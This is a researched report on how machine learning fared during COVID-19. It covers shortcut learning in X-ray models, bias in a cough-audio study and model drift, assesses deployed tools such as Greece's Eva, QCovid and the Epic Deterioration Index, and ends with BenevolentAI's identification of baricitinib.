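Replacing the children with adults would not have solved the problem. In April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni's *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* tested whether a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from with most of the lungs hidden. They used the main public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, which then held 144 frontal images, and three older collections, including the set of children's X-rays. They covered the middle of every image with a black square and trained an established network called AlexNet to identify the source. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999, so the edges of the picture, the contrast and the framing were enough to tell the collections apart.

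In most published studies, all the COVID-19 images came from that one collection, so a network could get the diagnosis right by recognizing the source. Maguolo and Nanni therefore ran a second experiment, again with the lungs hidden. They trained the network to tell the COVID-19 images apart from those in two of the older collections, then tested it with uninfected patients from the third. The AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 when the third collection contained mostly adults, and to 0.36 when it contained the children's X-rays. An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually ranked the uninfected children as more likely to have COVID-19 than the infected patients. It had learned to recognize the two collections of uninfected people used in training, and the children's X-rays didn't resemble either of them.

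The paper proposed that anyone who reports a score on these images should also report, as a baseline, the score with the lungs blacked out. Only the difference between the two scores can be credited to reading the lungs.

Their experiments prove that the shortcut was available, but not that diagnostic models used it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, looked for direct evidence. They used the same method as several well-known models, combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays from the same public collection with over 112,000 older X-rays from a single American hospital. Their network did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost about half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

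The team then found that the network relied partly on the small letter that a radiographer places on the film to mark the patient's left or right side, because the style of the letter differed between the two collections. When the researchers swapped these markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the infected patient and rose for the uninfected one, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently. A related experiment showed that networks could also pick up the cloudiness in the lungs that radiologists look for, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their model's performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

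They also ruled out model size as the cause, because simpler networks lost just as much performance. The loss also persisted when they counted a Spanish patient as infected only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. The problem was the training data, where every difference between the two sources was also a difference between infected and uninfected people. The researchers call this worst-case confounding. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek explained that it lets an AI system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

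External validation usually exposes this kind of shortcut, but some shortcuts work in more than one place, so even a good result at a second hospital is weaker evidence than it seems. Patients who are too ill to stand have their X-rays taken from front to back, while others are usually X-rayed from back to front. A network can detect the direction and use it as a sign of severe illness at almost any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both sets of data. If more men than women tested positive in both places, recognising sex would raise the external score too.

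*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed most clearly that the data were at fault. The study compared two models trained on datasets of similar size. One dataset was COVIDx, a popular public collection merged from several sources. The other contained X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The study tested both models on three other collections.

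| Training data | AUC on images from the same source | University of Wisconsin | Spanish hospitals | Multi-hospital US collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (merged public images) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford (one hospital group) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the perfect score was nearly useless on outside collections, while the one with the modest score did about as well there as before. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues built networks that could detect only differences in sharpness or contrast. They trained them on X-rays of people with no visible disease, after altering the sharpness or contrast of half the images. On COVIDx, the networks separated infected from uninfected patients with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81, although they had never been trained to recognise any illness. On the three outside collections, their AUCs were close to 0.5.

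This result is more encouraging about machine learning than the reviews are, because a network trained on suitable data learned something about COVID-19 that held up in other hospitals and in another country. But it also suggests that a realistic AUC for this task was about 0.78, since some infected people have normal X-rays. The scores above 0.95 that attracted attention in 2020 should have been a warning. More images of the same kind would not have helped much. COVIDx already had almost 30,000, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily stop a model from relying on shortcuts.

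### Recruitment bias in the UK audio study

A study can collect all its data in one country, with one protocol and reliable tests, and still create a false link through the way it recruits people. The best evidence comes from research on whether a phone could detect COVID-19 from a cough or a voice. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that this was possible, 44 of them with scores above 0.90, according to *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022). That study, part of the British government's pandemic response, was much larger and more careful than most of the earlier ones.

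Between March 2021 and March 2022, volunteers used a website to record themselves reading the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathing out sharply three times, and coughing. The final dataset covered 67,842 people with PCR results, of whom 23,514 were infected. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, including which people would go into each training and test set, so they could not choose a favourable comparison afterwards.

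They trained three kinds of model, and the best was a neural network that used recordings of the spoken sentence. It reached an AUC of 0.846 when they split the volunteers at random, as earlier studies had done. They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. They matched each infected person with an uninfected one of the same gender and age band, who had joined through the same channel and given the same answers about symptoms such as cough and sore throat. The same kind of network had an AUC of 0.619 on this matched set.

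The volunteers came from two sources. NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, mostly tested people because they had symptoms. REACT, a survey of infection in England, tested a random sample of people whether or not they felt ill, and most of them were healthy. As a result, 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. The researchers estimated that the figures in the general population would be about 65% and 20%.

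Recruitment strengthened the link between audible symptoms and COVID-19 in the data. Infected people without symptoms rarely took a test, so the data included almost none of them, and COVID-19 seemed to cause audible symptoms nearly every time. Recruitment can also link COVID-19 to symptoms it does not cause. If people with blocked noses are more likely to seek a test, and most of the uninfected volunteers come from a random survey, a blocked nose will look like a sign of COVID-19 even if colds cause most blocked noses. A network that detects blocked noses will then score well as a test for the virus.

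He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same recordings in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*. In the main training set, the recruitment channel alone predicted infection with an AUC of 0.997, but on the matched test set its AUC fell to 0.50. The researchers point out that this does not prove the networks could hear which channel a person came from. They also tested three other audio models on the matched set, two of them newer than the original study's network. None scored above 0.58, so the newer models did no better.

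Coppock and colleagues also calculated how well asking only whether the person had any symptoms would do in each setting. The scores below compare that question with their audio network.

| People in the test | AUC of the audio network | AUC of one question about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers as recruited | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched volunteers | 0.62 | 0.50 |

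The two columns are almost the same until matching makes the question useless, as one would expect if the network was mostly detecting symptoms, which people could have reported themselves. The remaining 0.62 may partly reflect a faint sound of the disease itself. It may also reflect things the researchers did not measure, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. Their attempts to separate these explanations were inconclusive.

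A fuller questionnaire did better than the recordings. In the simulated general population, a model that used only symptoms and personal details such as age and smoking had an AUC of 0.76. Adding the audio network's output raised this to 0.79, a small gain but too large to be chance. The title's claim of "no evidence" of improvement is slightly too strong for accuracy but fair for usefulness, because neither version was better in every setting when the researchers weighed infections prevented against the burden of isolating people. They also found that symptoms did better than audio in data from another team's earlier study, scoring 0.81 to the audio network's 0.68.

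Ordinary precautions did not reveal the problem. The researchers built one test set from regions, ethnic groups and first languages left out of the training data, and the network still scored 0.80. It scored 0.82 on people who joined after 29 November 2021. Both groups were recruited through the same two channels, so the false link was present in their data too. Matching exposed it, which was possible only because the study had recorded everyone's symptoms and recruitment channel.

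If the same figures held when screening 10,000 people at a time when 2% of the population is infected, 130 (65%) of the 200 infected people would have symptoms, and so would 1,960 (20%) of the 9,800 others. A tool that flags everyone with symptoms would therefore flag 2,090 people, of whom only 130, or 6%, are infected. It would also miss the 70 infected people without symptoms.

Among the study's volunteers, by contrast, 66% of those with symptoms were infected. Most of that difference is because infection was much more common among the volunteers, at 35%. Recruitment bias is clearer in the missed cases. Asking about symptoms missed 4% of infected volunteers but would miss 35% of infected people in the population. A health official who relied on the study's unadjusted figures would have expected to miss 8 out of 200 infected people, rather than about 70.

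Whether flagging 2,090 people is worthwhile depends on how much harm isolation does. Coppock and colleagues measured that harm in infections to compare it with the benefit. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect one other, and isolating somebody does as much harm as 0.02 of an infection. Isolating all 2,090 people then prevents 130 infections but does as much harm as about 42, for a net benefit of about 88 infections. If isolation does ten times as much harm, because people lose wages or schooling, the result is a net loss equal to 288 infections, even though the AUC is the same.

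### Drift

The faults described so far were already present when a team finished its model. Drift also affects sound models, because the disease, the patients or their treatment change after the developers collect their data.

In the simplest case, a model loses calibration but still ranks patients as well as before. Suppose a model built in the first wave gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of death, and 30 die. By the next wave, better treatment has cut every patient's risk by a third. The model still predicts 30 deaths among 100 similar patients, but only 20 occur. Its AUC, which measures only ranking, has not changed, so a team that reports only the AUC will miss the error. A doctor who reserves a scarce drug for patients above a 25% risk would now give it to people whose real risk is 20%. Because every risk fell by the same proportion, multiplying each prediction by two thirds would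 correct the predictions.

Other changes are harder to repair. Many countries vaccinated older people first, so for a time a vaccinated 80-year-old could be at lower risk than an unvaccinated 65-year-old. A model built before vaccines that used age would rank the two in the wrong order, and multiplying every prediction by the same number can't correct that. New variants changed how severe the average infection was. Hospitals also changed whom they admitted, depending on how many beds they had and how available tests were, so the same oxygen level on arrival might predict a different outcome.

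Neither internal validation nor a test at another hospital during the same wave can detect drift, because the test patients fell ill in the same months as the training patients. Detecting it requires patients who fell ill later, and few teams in 2020 could wait for them. In the 18-country study, the 4C Mortality Score was the most reliable model but still predicted too many deaths. Improvements in treatment may explain part of this, but the patients also came from different health systems, and the two effects are hard to separate.

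Drift was probably not the main reason for the failures of 2020, since many models did badly on patients from the same wave as their training data. Drift matters more for the few good models, because a hospital that adopts one has to keep checking it against recent deaths and recoveries. Those outcomes take weeks to become known, so in a fast-moving epidemic even a well-maintained model is calibrated to patients who fell ill weeks earlier.

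## Which tools were used, and what set them apart?

A few tools were used to make real decisions. Greece used a machine learning system to choose which travellers to test at its borders, and England used a statistical model to add 1.5 million people to its list of those most at risk. In both countries, the government already had a decision to make and either commissioned the tool or worked with its designers. Most other developers built a tool first and hoped a hospital would want it. Both tools reached the fourth of the five levels of contribution, which is changing decisions, but nobody has shown how many infections or deaths they prevented.

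### Choosing whom to test in Greece

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about one in six arriving households. Officials first planned to pick travellers at random, but from 6 August to 1 November they instead used a system called Eva at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Eva's designers Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes the system and is an early version of a paper published in Nature in 2021.

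Every household filled in a form at least a day before arriving, and Eva used it to sort travellers into types. A type was usually a country, though Eva split off a region if recent tests suggested it was riskier. Each day Eva used the past two weeks of test results to estimate what share of each type was infected, then divided the available tests among the types.

Infection rates were hard to estimate for small groups. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so a single positive among ten people from a small country would suggest an implausible rate of 10%. Eva used empirical Bayes, which pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly for groups with few tests. Suppose the average counts for as much as 500 tests with one positive. The small country's estimate is then 2 positives in 510 tests, or 0.39%. A country with 20 positives in 4,000 tests gets an estimate of 21 in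 4,500, or 0.47%, so it ranks as riskier.

Dividing up the tests is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but can learn about the others only by playing them. If Greece had tested only the types that looked riskiest, it would soon have had no recent results for the rest and could have missed a sudden outbreak. Eva therefore gave each type a score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. A type with a middling estimate from a few tests could outrank one with a slightly higher estimate from thousands.

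Laboratories took up to two days to return results. In the meantime, an uncertain type would have kept its high score, and Eva might have wasted tests on it. The designers therefore had the software treat pending tests as if they had already returned the expected result. That lowered the type's uncertainty at once, so Eva assigned the next tests to other types.

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In October the ratio fell to 1.36, because fewer people were arriving and Greece could test almost a third of them. The advantage shrinks as the share of travellers who can be tested grows, and it disappears if everyone can be tested.

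Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so these ratios were calculated using each traveller's chance of being picked. Suppose Eva tested 50% of one type of traveller and found 10 infections, and tested 5% of another type and found one. Random testing of 17% of all travellers would have found about 10 × 17 ÷ 50, or 3.4, in the first type and 1 × 17 ÷ 5, also 3.4, in the second. Eva's 11 infections would be 1.6 times the 6.8 from random testing.

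Random testing is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores everything on the forms. Bastani and colleagues also compared Eva with policies that tested more people from countries with more reported cases, more deaths or a higher share of positive tests. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these policies in the peak season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. Official statistics were a poor guide to infections among arriving travellers. Models that used only those statistics to predict which countries' travellers had an infection rate above 0.5% had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

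Eva changed decisions. It determined who took a test, and its estimates helped officials choose ten countries whose travellers had to show a negative result before arriving. Its designers estimate that imposing this requirement early kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number caught using Eva.

The effect on the epidemic inside Greece is unknown. Randomly testing a sixth of arrivals should catch about a sixth of infected travellers. The tool caught 1.85 times as many, which would be a little under a third, so more than two thirds probably still got in.

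The people who built the system produced all these figures, and privacy law prevents most outsiders from seeing the detailed data. A critic at the University of Piraeus argued in a short *Review and Commentary* (2021) that the methods and supporting material did not justify the designers' claims. The comparison with random testing is still fairly convincing because it uses real test results and known chances of selection. An independent team with the full data could settle whether the claims are justified.

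### Choosing whom to shield in England

England's shielding programme advised people at very high risk to stay at home. At first it selected them mainly by diagnosis, such as an organ transplant or certain cancers, which produced a list of about 2.2 million people. This approach could miss people whose risk came from several common factors, such as age, obesity, diabetes and poverty, so England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned QCovid, a model that could combine them.

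*Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* (Clift, Coupland and colleagues, 2020) describes a regression model built from family doctors' records linked to test results, hospital admissions and death records. The team trained it on 6.08 million adults and tested it on 2.17 million at other practices. The training data included 4,384 deaths, and the finished model has 40 inputs, according to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*. That is about 110 deaths per input, or roughly half as many within each sex, since the team fitted men and women separately. By comparison, the median new model in the BMJ review had 74 events in total.

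In the test data, the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 76% of the deaths, and the C index for men was 0.93. The best hospital models achieved about 0.80, but QCovid's task was easier because it ranked everyone from 19-year-olds to centenarians, and age alone separates most of the people who die of COVID-19 from most of those who don't. A list of the oldest 5% would also have included a large share of the deaths.

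The NHS began using QCovid in February 2021. It used the tool to add 1.5 million people to the shielding list, bringing the total to 3.7 million, according to the Office for National Statistics. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that about 820,000 of them, who had not yet received a vaccine invitation, moved up the queue.

The change mattered most for younger people. Of those added, 683,000 were over 70, and NHS England told doctors in a letter that this group should already have been offered a vaccine. But 275,000 were under 40, according to Pulse's *Quarter of a million under 40s prioritised for vaccination by QCovid*. England did not open vaccination to most people in their thirties until late May, so a 35-year-old on the list could get a first dose about three months sooner.

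Actual shielding may have changed less. An official quoted in *Coronavirus algorithm adds 1.7 million more people to England's shielding list* said people would be told by letter that the tool was more likely to overestimate their risk, and that they could choose whether to follow the advice. The tool also arrived late. By mid-February 2021, more than 118,000 people in the UK had already died within 28 days of a positive test.

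QCovid can also make vulnerable people look safer than they were. It predicts the chance of both catching COVID-19 and dying of it, and its training data come partly from a period when the most vulnerable people were already staying at home, which lowered their chance of infection. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults* (Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version for the omicron variant that largely avoids this problem by using only data from people who had tested positive.

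### A score for hospital patients

The 4C Mortality Score, the most reliable hospital model in the 18-country study, has much better evidence for its accuracy than for its effect on care. Its developers built it on data from 35,463 patients and tested it on 22,361 others (*Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*). The patients came from 260 British hospitals, and the test patients were admitted after the developers had built the model.

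A doctor can work out the score by hand from eight facts available at admission. A 72-year-old man gets 6 points for his age and 1 for his sex. One other chronic illness adds 1 point, a breathing rate of 24 adds 1, and an oxygen level of 90% adds 2. Being fully alert adds nothing. Slightly raised blood urea adds 1, and a high level of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, adds 2. His total is 14 out of 21. In the test group, 62% of patients with 15 points or more died, compared with 1% of those with 3 or fewer.

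The developers also tried a machine learning method based on decision trees, but it ranked patients only slightly better. With eight well-chosen measurements and data from tens of thousands of patients, a more flexible method could do little to improve the ranking.

The score performed well on new data, which is the second level, and probably reached the third, since anyone could use it. Later researchers studied how it might fit into care. Crocker-Buque, Myles and colleagues (2022), in *Using ISARIC 4C mortality score to predict dynamic changes in mortality risk*, recalculated it every 48 hours for 6,373 patients in London, and another team checked it in Ontario. Both teams used existing records, so neither study could show that a doctor treated anyone differently because of the score. It also isn't obvious what a doctor should do after learning that a patient has a 40% risk of death, whereas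 Eva produced a list of people to test.

### Forecasting deaths and cases

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept a public record of epidemic forecasts that anyone could check within weeks. Most model builders had no such record. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the hub with a university laboratory in April 2020. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. Each team had to submit its forecast before the outcome was known, so these were prospective tests.

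Each week the Hub combined the entries into one forecast, called an ensemble. For most of the period it used the median of the entries. If five models predict 800, 900, 1,000, 1,200 and 3,000 deaths, the median is 1,000, while the average is 1,380 because of one extreme entry. The Hub did the same for the upper and lower ends of the forecasts' ranges.

The deliberately naive baseline predicted that next week's number would equal the latest one, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* describes the same kind of baseline in Europe's version of the Hub.

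Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Only about two thirds of the 27 individual models they assessed beat the baseline. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, looked only at 2021 and used a different scoring method. They found that most of the 22 models they tested did worse than a naive baseline, and many gave ranges that were much too narrow. The CDC's ensemble again performed well, so the results support combining forecasts more strongly than they support any particular model.

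Forecasts of cases were less useful. Most still beat the baseline, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, but they failed when people most needed them, as the winter 2020, delta and omicron waves grew. During those periods, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. Deaths are easier to predict because they come weeks after infection, so many of the people who will die next week are already among the reported cases. Case forecasters have no such advance signal and have to guess when people's behaviour or the virus will change.

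Machine learning's contribution is hard to assess separately because teams combined it with other methods. One group trained a neural network to correct the errors of an ordinary epidemic simulation, and the data scientist Youyang Gu used machine learning to choose the settings for his own simulation. No single model, whatever its methods, matched the ensemble's consistency in forecasting deaths.

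The CDC published the ensemble every week, which puts it at the third level. Some officials probably planned staff or supplies with it in mind, but a particular decision can rarely be traced to a forecast that many people consult alongside much other information.

### Did BlueDot give early warning?

Human volunteers posted a notice about the Wuhan outbreak a day before BlueDot's alert, which is probably the most famous success credited to AI in the pandemic. The alert therefore didn't improve on the best warning already available. Software like BlueDot's scans news and official notices in many languages, so it cannot flag an outbreak until somebody has written about it. It can save time for people who don't read those languages or follow those sources, a real benefit but a smaller one than an earlier warning would be.

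BlueDot also used airline data to list the cities that travellers from Wuhan were most likely to reach. Bangkok was at the top, and in mid-January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. The list was useful, but anyone with the passenger numbers for flights out of Wuhan could have produced much the same one.

BlueDot's clients received the alert, so it reached the third level. Evidence for the fourth would be a client who closed an office, ordered masks or screened passengers sooner than they would have without it. The usual account includes no such example, and most governments did little for weeks after both the human and the automated warnings.

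### A tool in use before anyone had tested it

Hospitals in the United States began using the Epic Deterioration Index on COVID-19 patients in 2020, before anyone had published an independent test of the index on these patients. Epic, which sells the electronic records software that many hospitals use, had designed the index to warn staff that a patient was likely to die, need resuscitation or move to intensive care. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that the index updates every 15 minutes and that Epic has not published the details of how it works.

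The index's main advantage was that it was already built into the records system, so a hospital could try it without new equipment or a data team. An academic group with a better model would first have had to connect it to each hospital's records.

The eventual tests had mixed results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools seven studies with about 543,000 hospital stays and finds an average AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 that Epic had reported. Few of the new COVID-19 models stayed that close to their reported performance. A 2021 study of COVID-19 patients only, by Singh and colleagues, also found an AUC of 0.79. At the threshold they examined, 74% of the patients whom the index flagged deteriorated, but it missed 61% of those who deteriorated. According to the review, limiting the study to COVID-19 patients may have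 biased the result. That is a fair objection to using the figure for hospital patients in general, but a doctor on a COVID-19 ward in 2020 needed to know how well the index worked for COVID-19 patients.

Other results were worse. In one large study from 2024, at a threshold that caught half the patients who deteriorated, only 6% of alerts were correct. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* compared Epic's index with a rival called MCURES. For finding high-risk patients in their first five days in hospital, Epic's index had an AUC of 0.63 and MCURES had 0.80. To catch 80% of those patients, Epic's index would also flag 46 of every 100 others, compared with 24 for MCURES. Adding a neural network that analyzed chest X-rays raised the AUCs to just 0.66 and 0.81.

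The index therefore reached the third level before the second. Doctors who relied on it in spring 2020 weren't reckless, but they had no way of knowing whether it would work in their own hospital. It turned out to rank patients reasonably well in many hospitals.

### Why most tools went unused

Hospitals adopted very few of the hundreds of published models. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2021) write in *Integrating artificial intelligence in bedside care for covid-19 and future pandemics* that only a small minority went into use and that none became widespread. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reached a similar view in its *COVID-19 Repository & Public Attitudes*, based on 118 examples of how organisations, mostly British, used data against the pandemic. These organisations relied mostly on ordinary data analysis, such as tracking which hospitals had spare equipment.

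Tools that diagnosed COVID-19 from scans mostly lost their purpose once PCR tests became widely available. In March 2020 the American College of Radiology had already advised doctors against using CT as a first test for the disease. Many developers used PCR results to label their training scans, so even a perfect model trained on those labels could only have reproduced the PCR result. Its one possible advantage was speed, and that advantage shrank as laboratories got faster. A model with a realistic AUC of about 0.78 was of little use to a hospital that could get a reliable test result the same day.

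Models that predicted how patients would fare had no such competitor, but hospitals' computer systems often weren't ready for them. Yu and colleagues note that the necessary information may be spread across bedside monitors, typed notes and unconnected databases. Hospitals also define terms differently, so "urgent" may refer to different kinds of care at different hospitals. During the pandemic, many hospitals turned ordinary wards into temporary intensive care units, which could cause errors in software designed for the old layout. A model that reads scans may need a connection to the hospital's image archive and dictation system, and few managers would risk upgrading those during an emergency.

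The same obstacles had already limited what developers could build. One hospital rarely had enough patients in early 2020, and pooling records from several hospitals took months of legal and ethical review. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data science and AI in the age of COVID-19*, based on workshops with 96 participants, reports that the most consistent message was the importance of robust and timely data, and at times the lack of it.

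The Turing report's summary credits data scientists and AI researchers with "many contributions" to Britain's response, including work that made the NHS contact tracing app more accurate. MIT Technology Review concluded from the same report that AI had made little or no impact. The summary may be more favorable partly because the participants were largely describing their own field's work. It also covers data science of every kind, much of which was not AI, while the magazine's conclusion was about AI alone.

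Good evidence also came too late. The first wave peaked in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2020. QCovid's developers published their results that October, and the 18-country comparison of hospital models appeared in 2022. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues showed that a chest X-ray model trained on one hospital group's patients worked elsewhere. Hospital managers would have had to either spend the worst months without a tool or choose among hundreds with almost no good evidence.

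Researchers could have shortened the delay by testing existing models instead of building new ones. If they had, Wynants told MIT Technology Review, "maybe we'd have something that could really help in the clinic by now." Researchers can publish a paper on a new model even if nobody uses it, but Bilal Mateen, a doctor at the Wellcome Trust and an editor of the Turing report, told the magazine that academics get no reward for the final work of bringing a tool to patients.

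### What the useful tools had in common

Some tools may have succeeded because they had large, representative data, a specific decision to inform or quick feedback, though few had all three.

| Tool | Data | Decision it served | Feedback on its predictions | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Few at first, then thousands of tests a day | Which travellers to test | Within two days | 4 |
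| QCovid | About 8 million adults | Whom to shield and vaccinate early | Months | 4 |
| 4C Mortality Score | About 58,000 patients in 260 hospitals | None in particular | Weeks | 2, probably 3 |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | National and state counts | None in particular | Weekly | 3 |
| Epic index | Details not public | Which patients to check | Days, if a hospital kept track | 3, before level 2 |
| BlueDot | News, notices and flight data | Left to each client | Weeks | 3 |

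Of these features, having a specific decision to inform seems to matter most for whether a tool changes anything. The two tools at level 4 each answered a question that a government had to settle anyway, and that government could act on the answer. Eva's designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, met Greece's COVID-19 committee twice a week. They say in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that they chose methods they could explain to officials, partly so that nobody would dismiss the tests of uncertain groups as a waste. The 4C score had excellent data but no comparable user, and there is little sign that it changed care.

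Data matter more for a tool's accuracy. QCovid and the 4C score performed well largely because their developers had data on thousands of deaths. Eva is a partial exception because it started without a large dataset. But it collected data from the people it was meant to assess, which avoided the mismatch between training data and real patients that ruined many imaging models.

A tool could work without quick feedback. QCovid used data from the first wave to guide decisions ten months later, which worked because the main risk factors, above all age, stayed much the same. Greece could not have relied on data that old, since infection rates among travellers could change within days. Quick feedback was also not enough to make case forecasts reliable, as teams saw their errors every week and still missed the start of the next wave.

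Six tools are too few to prove a pattern, particularly since they were included because people used them or wrote about them. Some tools that failed may have had the same advantages, and official backing can put a tool into use quickly whether or not it is any good. For example, the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in August 2020 to set grades for cancelled exams had national data on past results and served a decision that officials could not avoid. It lowered about 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and ministers abandoned it within days.

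## Did machine learning help find treatments and vaccines?

Machine learning helped find one treatment that saves lives. In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a drug discovery company in London, used AI software to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. They chose baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, and large randomised trials later showed that it lowers the death rate among hospital patients. Another team's computer search listed steroids, which also save lives, but doctors had thought of those without the search. Machine learning played only a small part in the vaccines and in Paxlovid, the best-known antiviral pill.

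### How BenevolentAI found baricitinib

BenevolentAI already had a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as "this drug blocks that protein" or "this protein is involved in that disease". The company had built it to design new drugs, using dozens of biomedical databases and software that extracts links from scientific papers. According to *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021), the graph held little about the new virus, so before using it, the team ran the software on recent coronavirus papers, which added about 40,000 links.

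The scientists then searched the graph for the human proteins most closely linked to the virus and found 556. The top-ranked proteins included ACE2, which suggested that the links were sensible, because the virus uses ACE2 to enter cells. The software drew the proteins as a network and grouped the ones that interact. To focus on viral entry, the team kept 250 proteins that papers often mentioned alongside it. One small group in this network included AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in material from outside, a process called endocytosis.

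The scientists suspected that the virus entered cells the same way. They added more proteins involved in endocytosis, then others involved in inflammation, because severe cases involved an overactive immune response. Finally, they searched the graph for approved drugs that acted on both processes and found 16.

People chose among the 16 drugs by working out what each would do at a normal dose. Nine bound too weakly to AAK1 and related enzymes. Sunitinib, a cancer drug, bound AAK1 most strongly, but too little of it circulates freely in the blood to dampen inflammation. Fedratinib, another cancer drug, is 30 to 100 times less potent in living cells than in a test tube, while baricitinib is only two to five times less potent. The whole search took 48 hours, and the company's scientists recommended baricitinib in *The Lancet* in February 2020.

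Much of this was not machine learning in the usual sense. Smith and colleagues say the software used machine learning to extract links from papers, but the model that added the coronavirus links followed fixed rules. A standard clustering method grouped the proteins, and the last step was a database query followed by arithmetic done by pharmacologists. The software's main advantage was that it let a few people search biological findings from millions of papers in two days.

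### What the trials found

Three large randomised trials tested baricitinib. ACTT-2, run by the US National Institutes of Health, gave every patient the antiviral remdesivir and added either baricitinib or a placebo. COV-BARRIER, funded by baricitinib's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, added the drug to standard care. RECOVERY, a British trial run from Oxford, also added it to standard care, but with far more patients.

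| Trial | Patients | Died within 28 days with baricitinib | Died within 28 days without it | Estimated effect on the death rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% | 35% lower | 61% lower to 9% higher |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8.1% | 13.1% | 43% lower | 22% to 59% lower |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12.4% | 13.6% | 13% lower | 1% to 23% lower |

The estimates differ slightly from a plain comparison of the percentages because they account for when patients died and, in RECOVERY, for a small age difference between the groups.

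ACTT-2's main result was faster recovery. According to *Janus Kinase Inhibitors and Coronavirus Disease (COVID)-19*, patients typically recovered in seven days with baricitinib and eight without it. Among those on high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask, the times were 10 and 18 days. Smith and colleagues cite its 35% reduction in deaths as confirmation that the drug works, but ACTT-2 was too small to establish that effect. COV-BARRIER's result on deaths is stronger, although the trial missed its main target of stopping patients from getting worse.

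RECOVERY found a much smaller benefit. In *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, the Oxford team pooled its result with eight earlier trials of baricitinib and similar drugs. The earlier trials alone suggested a 43% reduction in deaths, but adding RECOVERY lowered the estimate to 20%. The team could not say whether chance or differences in patients and other treatments explained the gap. If 14 of 100 hospital patients would otherwise die, a 20% reduction saves about three of them. Almost all the patients in RECOVERY were already taking steroids, the standard treatment, so this benefit adds to that of steroids.

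Baricitinib therefore improved outcomes for patients, the fifth level of contribution, which no prediction model is known to have reached. The World Health Organization strongly recommended it for severe cases in January 2022. BenevolentAI published its prediction before any trial had tested the drug in COVID-19 patients.

### Would doctors have tried it anyway?

Doctors would probably have tried a drug like baricitinib without the search, but perhaps some months later. Baricitinib blocks Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals, including those from IL-6, a protein raised in severe COVID-19. Doctors were already trying to block IL-6 with other drugs. In February 2020, Chinese doctors began a small randomised trial of ruxolitinib, another JAK inhibitor. Of the eight JAK inhibitor trials that the Oxford team found, five tested ruxolitinib or tofacitinib and three tested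 baricitinib. By the end of 2020, geneticists had linked life-threatening COVID-19 to high activity of the gene TYK2, whose protein baricitinib also inhibits, which gave a separate reason to test the drug.

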